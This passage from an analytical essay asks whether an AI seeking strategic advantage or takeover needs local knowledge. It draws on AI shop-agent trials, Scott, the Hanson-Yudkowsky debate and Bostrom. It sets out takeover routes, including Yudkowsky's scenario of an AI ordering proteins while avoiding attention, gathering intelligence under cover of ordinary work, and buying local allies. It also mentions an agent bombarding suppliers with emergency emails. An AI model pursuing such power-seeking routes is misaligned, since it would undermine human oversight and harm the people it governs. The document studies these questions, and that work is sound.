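The trials probably make learning on the job look easier than it usually is. Andon Labs employs the staff in both public businesses and guarantees their pay, so the staff have little reason to withhold information from the agent. They also make up for its mistakes. Felix, a clerk in San Francisco, said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. If Felix left, the shop might lose much of its accumulated knowledge about its customers and premises.

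The agents' mistakes also cost little money. Mona could waste $106 on deliveries and order again the next day, and in the second phase of Project Vend a person had to approve each of Claudius's purchases. But some mistakes inconvenienced outsiders. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order, and Willison objects that neither the suppliers nor the police had agreed to take part in an experiment.

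The agents are also hard to compare with human shopkeepers, because journalists and the companies tend to report the strangest mistakes and nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have fired the worker who was late much sooner.

Most of the people who deceived Claudius did it for fun, and some of their colleagues corrected Claudius. Outside a trial like this, an agent would also have to learn from people who profit from misleading it. The baristas had nothing to lose by explaining that the kitchen had no stove, but a fixer who shared contacts with an agent could lose business.

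## Does strategic advantage need local knowledge, or only the means to get it?

Step 1 of the sceptical argument is that gaining and holding power depends on knowing particular people, sites and arrangements, such as which fixer can get a permit approved and what that fixer wants in return. The opposing view is that someone seeking power needs only the means to find such things out in time. History gives some support to each view. Conquerors and kings have often ruled places they knew little about, but when they wanted more from those places, such as a tax on every field, they had to collect local facts, which took generations and met resistance.

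### Rules that only residents know

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) details what central governments miss. Scott describes an imaginary village, based on customs he had read about or come across. Every seven years the village redistributes its cropland by family size and number of able-bodied adults. After the main harvest the fields become common land, where any family may graze animals. A fruit tree belongs to the family that planted it, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. If a storm blows the tree down, the family keeps the trunk, the immediate neighbours get the branches, and any poorer villager may take the twigs. After a failed harvest, many of these rules change.

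Everyone who lives in the village understands its system. An official who tried to write it down would need many clauses and sub-clauses, and the result would freeze arrangements that villagers constantly adapt. It would also be of little use in the next village. Scott suggests testing whether a place has some protection from outside control by asking whether a stranger needs a local guide to find the way. His example is the Casbah, the old quarter of Algiers, where Algerian fighters held out against the French.

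*Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters* quotes Scott, who blames the failure of grand state plans on planners who greatly overestimated their own intelligence and underestimated their subjects'. This only partly supports the sceptics. Planners who don't ask will miss a great deal, but their failure doesn't show that they couldn't have found it out.

### Accumulated detail or general insight

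*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects arguments between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began debating in 2008 whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind.

Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many small, separate things it knows). He followed the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in thinking that content mattered more. Lenat's experience with an early self-improving program had convinced him that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He later led Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

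Hanson compared minds to cities. New York works because very many details fit together, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest. He also pointed to the inventor Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding within a few years and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson concluded that good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

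This differs from the sceptical argument because Hanson expected machines to become extremely capable, largely because people would transfer so much of what they knew to them. He doubted that one project would get far ahead while others could share the same content. He said he would be proved wrong by a design so good that an AI starting with almost no knowledge might within weeks know more than the rest of the world combined, but he thought such a design very unlikely. Both men therefore treated local knowledge as something a machine could acquire, and they disagreed about how fast one machine could do it alone.

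Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained hardly any real knowledge. He argued that a chess program would play just as well if someone replaced every name in it with random symbols, while Cyc would lose nearly everything it seemed to know. Hanson replied that the same replacement would leave a person unable to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky's view of Cyc has held up better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, lists the project's lack of promise among the predictions that are easy to judge. One reader goes further in a comment there, arguing that Hanson's view left little room for deep learning, in which one general method produces many different skills.

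Deep learning is a general method that has replaced typing facts in by hand, but it works by absorbing an enormous amount of content, so a system still has to get the facts from somewhere. Bojie Li's tests found that, among models of a fixed size, scientific reasoning had improved much faster than knowledge of obscure facts.

### Ability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that debates about AI should focus on power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. If AI is another such tool, people who use it will share in the power it brings.

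Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An actor who didn't know how a coalition worked might try to make up for that by forecasting what its members would do or by persuading them. If these predictions are right, neither method would give AI much of an advantage over a skilled politician. Clear wins for AI over trained teams at either task would be evidence against the prediction about that task.

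They also describe knowledge that nobody can look up or ask for because it doesn't exist yet. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity brought factories little benefit. Owners then learned to rearrange their buildings and jobs around it, which took experiments across many industries. Even with perfect access to every factory owner in 1890, an agent would have had to run experiments to get this knowledge, and societies limit experiments on people and institutions because mistakes can do serious harm.

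One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly using the doctors' diagnoses. The developer found this out only after hospitals had begun to use the tool.

These arguments apply best to slow change across an economy. The essay leaves out military AI. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow economic effects is separate from their case that society can withstand misuse. A thief can benefit from AI without the reorganisation that a company needs first.

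### Finding out when it matters

Some plans need little local knowledge, which supports the case for acquiring it on demand. In Yudkowsky's example of how an AI might gain an overwhelming lead in technology, the AI begins by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours. The plan requires money, a supplier and knowledge of chemistry, but almost no facts about particular people. Yudkowsky also stressed that some knowledge is far more useful than its size suggests. Calculus, for example, makes a whole range of problems easier, so someone who knows it needs to memorise fewer answers.

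In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligent AI with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. People decide that fate mostly by clearing or protecting forests, which doesn't require knowing which male leads which group. The comparison is less helpful for a contest between people and AI, because people, unlike gorillas, can hire lawyers, hide records and form alliances against an opponent.

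Bostrom discusses an extreme form of strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority that lets an agent achieve complete world domination. The entry adds that what counts as enough depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The knowledge an agent needs, and what it takes to gain a smaller lead, also depend on its situation. No human government has complete local knowledge, so an AI, or a group using one, would need only enough to do better than its rivals.

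Rulers and executives already manage with little local knowledge by relying on other people. Early modern states usually collected taxes from whole communities, and only the local nobility and clergy regularly dealt with individual households. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* summarizes Hayek's view that a buyer in a market needs to know only the price, not the details of production.

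A drawback of relying on others for local knowledge is that they gain power of their own. When France ruled the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks and interpreters were the intermediaries between French officials and farmers who could not read the new land documents. According to Scott, some of these intermediaries used the paperwork to become landlords of whole villages.

AI might reduce this dependence by codifying what local people know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will grow larger and that local managers will have less freedom to decide. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but also describe conditions that could favour local control.

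Unlike an outsider, a headquarters can make sharing knowledge part of the job. Evidence from firms is therefore more useful for understanding how existing power could become more concentrated than how a newcomer could gain power. It is still relevant to step 1, because a government or company could use AI to learn much more about the people already under its authority.

### How states learned who held the land

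Taxing whole communities required little local knowledge, but it lost the state money. Local officials had good reason to understate the number of residents and the size of fields, and to exaggerate the damage from storms and droughts. The central government could suspect this but could not prove it in any particular village.

The solution was the cadastral map, which shows every plot of land, usually with a number. A register links each plot to the owner who must pay tax on it. With both documents, a new official could administer a district from an office. In 1607 the English surveyor John Norden was already selling his services to the aristocracy by promising that a lord could see an entire estate from a chair.

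A national map was much harder to get. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's chief minister for finance, proposed a survey of all France, but the aristocracy and clergy blocked it in 1679 to protect their taxing powers and exemptions. France was not thoroughly mapped until Napoleon's time, more than a century later. England took even longer, partly because lawyers there earned money from the existing system.

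States often mapped colonies before their own territory, because a conquered population had less power to refuse. After Oliver Cromwell's army conquered Ireland, William Petty directed an English survey of its land, buildings, people and cattle. Because the detailed knowledge came after the conquest, this case counts against step 1 as a claim about gaining power. Colbert's failure supports step 1 as a claim about using power, since even a strong monarchy could not get the facts it wanted while well-organised groups obstructed it.

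The finished records also contained errors. In the early twentieth century, the Russian government tried to turn villagers' scattered strips of land into separate farms. In the village of Novoselok it created 17, each with meadow, cropland and forest. Elsewhere, some peasants registered a new farm but kept working their old strips. During the First World War, nobody in government knew how much grain or how many animals it could reasonably take from each place, so the levies ruined some farmers while others hoarded. The Bolsheviks had the same problem after 1917.

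Even an accurate map left out much of what mattered. It showed a field's shape and owner but not its soil, usual crops or distance from a market. Officials could add these details, but they required judgement, were open to fraud and soon went out of date. Scott compares the map to a photograph of a river because it recorded a single moment. Clerks noted each later sale, inheritance and new road on the map until it was unreadable and surveyors had to draw a new one.

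States also simplified the places themselves, so that they had less to learn. Thomas Jefferson proposed dividing the land west of the Ohio River into squares, and a clerk who had never been there could then register a plot. The surveyors ignored the people already living on much of that land, along with their systems of common property. In Paris, where rebels had put up barricades nine times in the 25 years before 1851, the government later built wide boulevards, partly to make revolts easier to put down. Simplifying a place is an alternative to having or acquiring local knowledge, but only someone who already holds a great deal of power can do it.

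In the early nineteenth century, a French deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect and classify every rural practice in France and make them law. Practices differed from farm to farm, so any written version would have been partly arbitrary. It would also have favoured the local notables, who were best placed to get their own preferences written down. Today a language model could record thousands of versions of a custom and keep them up to date with little effort. That would solve the problem of variety, but somebody would still have to decide whose version counted.

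### A plan that depends on 20 facts

Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts about a place, such as who must sign a permit, who owns the access road and which officials refuse to work together. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each fact, independently of the others, its chance of being right about all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The plan would start from at least one false belief about seven times in eight. Now suppose the agent checks every fact and the check corrects nine in ten of its errors. It is then right about each fact 99 per cent of the time, and its chance of being right about all 20 is

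0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Sceptics can point out that 90 per cent accuracy is far too low for a plan with many parts. The agent that compiled profiles of computer scientists got about 93 per cent of its facts right, and at that rate it would get all 20 facts right only 23 per cent of the time. Their opponents can reply that, starting from 90 per cent accuracy, one good round of checking raises the chance of getting all 20 right from 12 to 82 per cent, and that checking takes a machine little effort.

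The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the plan. If the plan can survive two errors, it has a 68 per cent chance of working even without any checks. Most plans in business and politics can survive some errors, because people notice problems and adjust.

It also assumes that the errors are independent. If all 20 facts come from one dishonest clerk, most may be wrong together. A check helps only if it draws on a source with different motives. When a whole village gains by hiding part of its harvest, measuring a sample of the crop will correct far more errors than asking a second villager.

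The result also depends on the aim. Someone who needs a foothold in any one of ten districts, and has an independent 12 per cent chance in each, will succeed somewhere 73 per cent of the time. A government that needs its plans to work in all ten districts at once will succeed only 13 per cent of the time, even after checks have raised its chance in each to 82 per cent. Local ignorance is therefore a much greater handicap to someone who has to succeed in many places than to someone who needs to succeed in only one.

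### Why asking may fail

An agent can't check a fact it doesn't know it needs. A visitor to Scott's village in a good year wouldn't see its famine rules, under which childless women who married into the village get no food and must return to where they were born. A visitor who had read about other villages might think to ask what happens when the harvest fails. An agent can likewise use general knowledge to work out what to ask, and language models have a great deal of it. But an agent may fail to use that knowledge, as the Stockholm café's agent did when it ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

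How quickly an agent can get local knowledge depends on what it has to wait for. Yudkowsky argued that a week is not a short time, because an ordinary processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week. But many local facts don't become available any sooner to an agent that thinks faster. The proteins in his own example still take 72 hours to arrive. A planning board may meet once a month, and nobody can see how a new tax affects a harvest before the harvest. An agent that runs thousands of conversations at once can learn much faster than one official could, but only about things that somebody already knows.

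Lying informants are the most serious problem, because even great power doesn't solve it. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how China's leaders have used economic statistics to judge provincial officials, who then manipulated the statistics. Officials have also stopped people from complaining to the central government, which removed another source of information. Under Mao, provincial reports exaggerated harvests, so the central authorities took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved.

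The famine is terrible evidence of the harm false local information can do, but Mao's party stayed in power. The people who relied on the false reports were not the ones who starved, and rulers willing to let others suffer for their mistakes can stay in power despite a great deal of ignorance. Step 1 is more convincing for rulers who need consent or who want the places they govern to do well.

Even if AI agents passed a leader's orders down without distortion, the leader would still need information from people with something to hide. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who predicted that a chief executive's orders would go straight to millions of obedient agents instead of losing accuracy at every level. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials who know an AI system is judging them can shape the documents it reads. They leave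 open whether leaders or subordinates would gain more.

By punishing open dissent, dictatorships also remove much of the behaviour that a model would need to learn from to predict the next revolt. More surveillance can reveal what people say in public or on their phones without revealing what they would do if they thought the government was about to fall.

An actor who asks many questions may also give its plans away. Commoners in eighteenth-century Europe tended to see a land survey as a pretext for a new tax, and nobles saw it as a threat to their privileges. Hanson argued that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world would look like declaring war. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI avoids attention because it improves mainly by internal means. Avoiding attention would be harder for an AI that first had to question thousands of officials.

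But questions attract less attention when they are part of ordinary work. A company that sells an AI assistant to town halls has a reason to learn how each town handles permits, and officials may be glad to explain. Companies would presumably learn much of the local knowledge that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to codify in this way, and someone who later wanted to misuse it would not need to ask for it again.

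Finally, facts change. If each of the 20 facts in the plan has a 1 per cent chance of changing in any month, there is a 55 per cent chance that all of them will still be true after three months, but only a 9 per cent chance after a year. Collecting them once is enough for a single purchase, but someone who wants to govern has to keep collecting them, and so has to stay on good terms with the people who provide them.

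Those people may also stop learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who get good AI advice make less effort to learn about their own situation. In the model, that effort also adds to the knowledge their community shares. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort enough, the shared knowledge eventually disappears. This result follows from the model's assumptions and has not been observed, but it describes one way that a system that depends on what local people learn could cause them to learn less.

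### Routes that need few local facts and routes that need many

How much local knowledge an actor needs depends on how it is supposed to gain an advantage. The table lists five routes, with a judgement of how much local knowledge each one needs and the evidence that would count against that judgement.

| Route to advantage | Need for local facts | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Low | Agents with good equipment keep failing because other laboratories have unwritten skills they cannot learn |
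| Software | Low | Products keep failing until their makers have studied each customer's habits in person |
| Finance | Low for widely traded assets | Traders with local contacts consistently beat agents that use only public data |
| Governing a district | High | Newly arrived agents govern as well as experienced officials, without local advisers |
| Holding a coalition | High, and the facts change often | Agents keep rival groups together using only public information |

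Mathematics is the clearest case for the first row. A proof is valid everywhere, and models have solved long-standing problems without knowing anything about the people who posed them. Laboratory research needs more local knowledge, since a particular machine may have faults that only its operators know about. Millions of people can use the same software, although large organisations often want it adapted to how they work. Prices in a busy market already reflect much of what local people know, but the decision to lend to a small farm depends on the particular farmer and field.

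An actor that succeeds on one of the first three routes could then pay for the local knowledge that the other two require. With a valuable technology, it can hire guides, buy records and offer allies a share of the profits. This is the best argument for acquisition on demand, because general ability then has to succeed only once, in a field that suits it. The sceptics' best reply is that money attracts people who pretend to know things, and an actor that can't judge local advice may buy a lot of bad advice.

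From 1945 to 1949, the United States had a strategic advantage as the only country with the atomic bomb. Building it took physics and industry, but hardly any knowledge of life in Soviet towns. The United States could use the bomb to threaten those towns, but running them would have required local knowledge. An American administrator sent to Ukraine would have needed to learn which local officials people trusted, and many residents would have had reasons to lie about it.

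It is uncertain whether one large AI system could do that kind of learning for many places at once. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a single global system for combining people's beliefs with local ones. In its model, replacing specialised local systems with the global one makes learning worse in at least one respect, while local systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting the paper considers. This result is theoretical, and it supports local systems more than local control, because one company or government could own a separate system in every district.

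Governing also involves choices that more facts don't settle. Farrell and Shalizi recall that during the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military production against civilian needs. Officials couldn't calculate how many civilian goods a tank was worth, so at every level they had to keep bargaining and adjusting. An agent trying to hold a coalition together would face the same task with less authority. It could find out what each group wanted last month, but the groups might want something different once they learned what it had promised the others.

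Step 1 would be very hard to defend if agents sent to unfamiliar districts, with a budget but no local allies, were governing them well within months despite real opposition. The opposing view would be hard to defend if capable agents with money, authority and time kept failing there, each time because they had not managed to get a fact that residents knew. Trials in small shops are far from either test because the staff wanted the agents to succeed.
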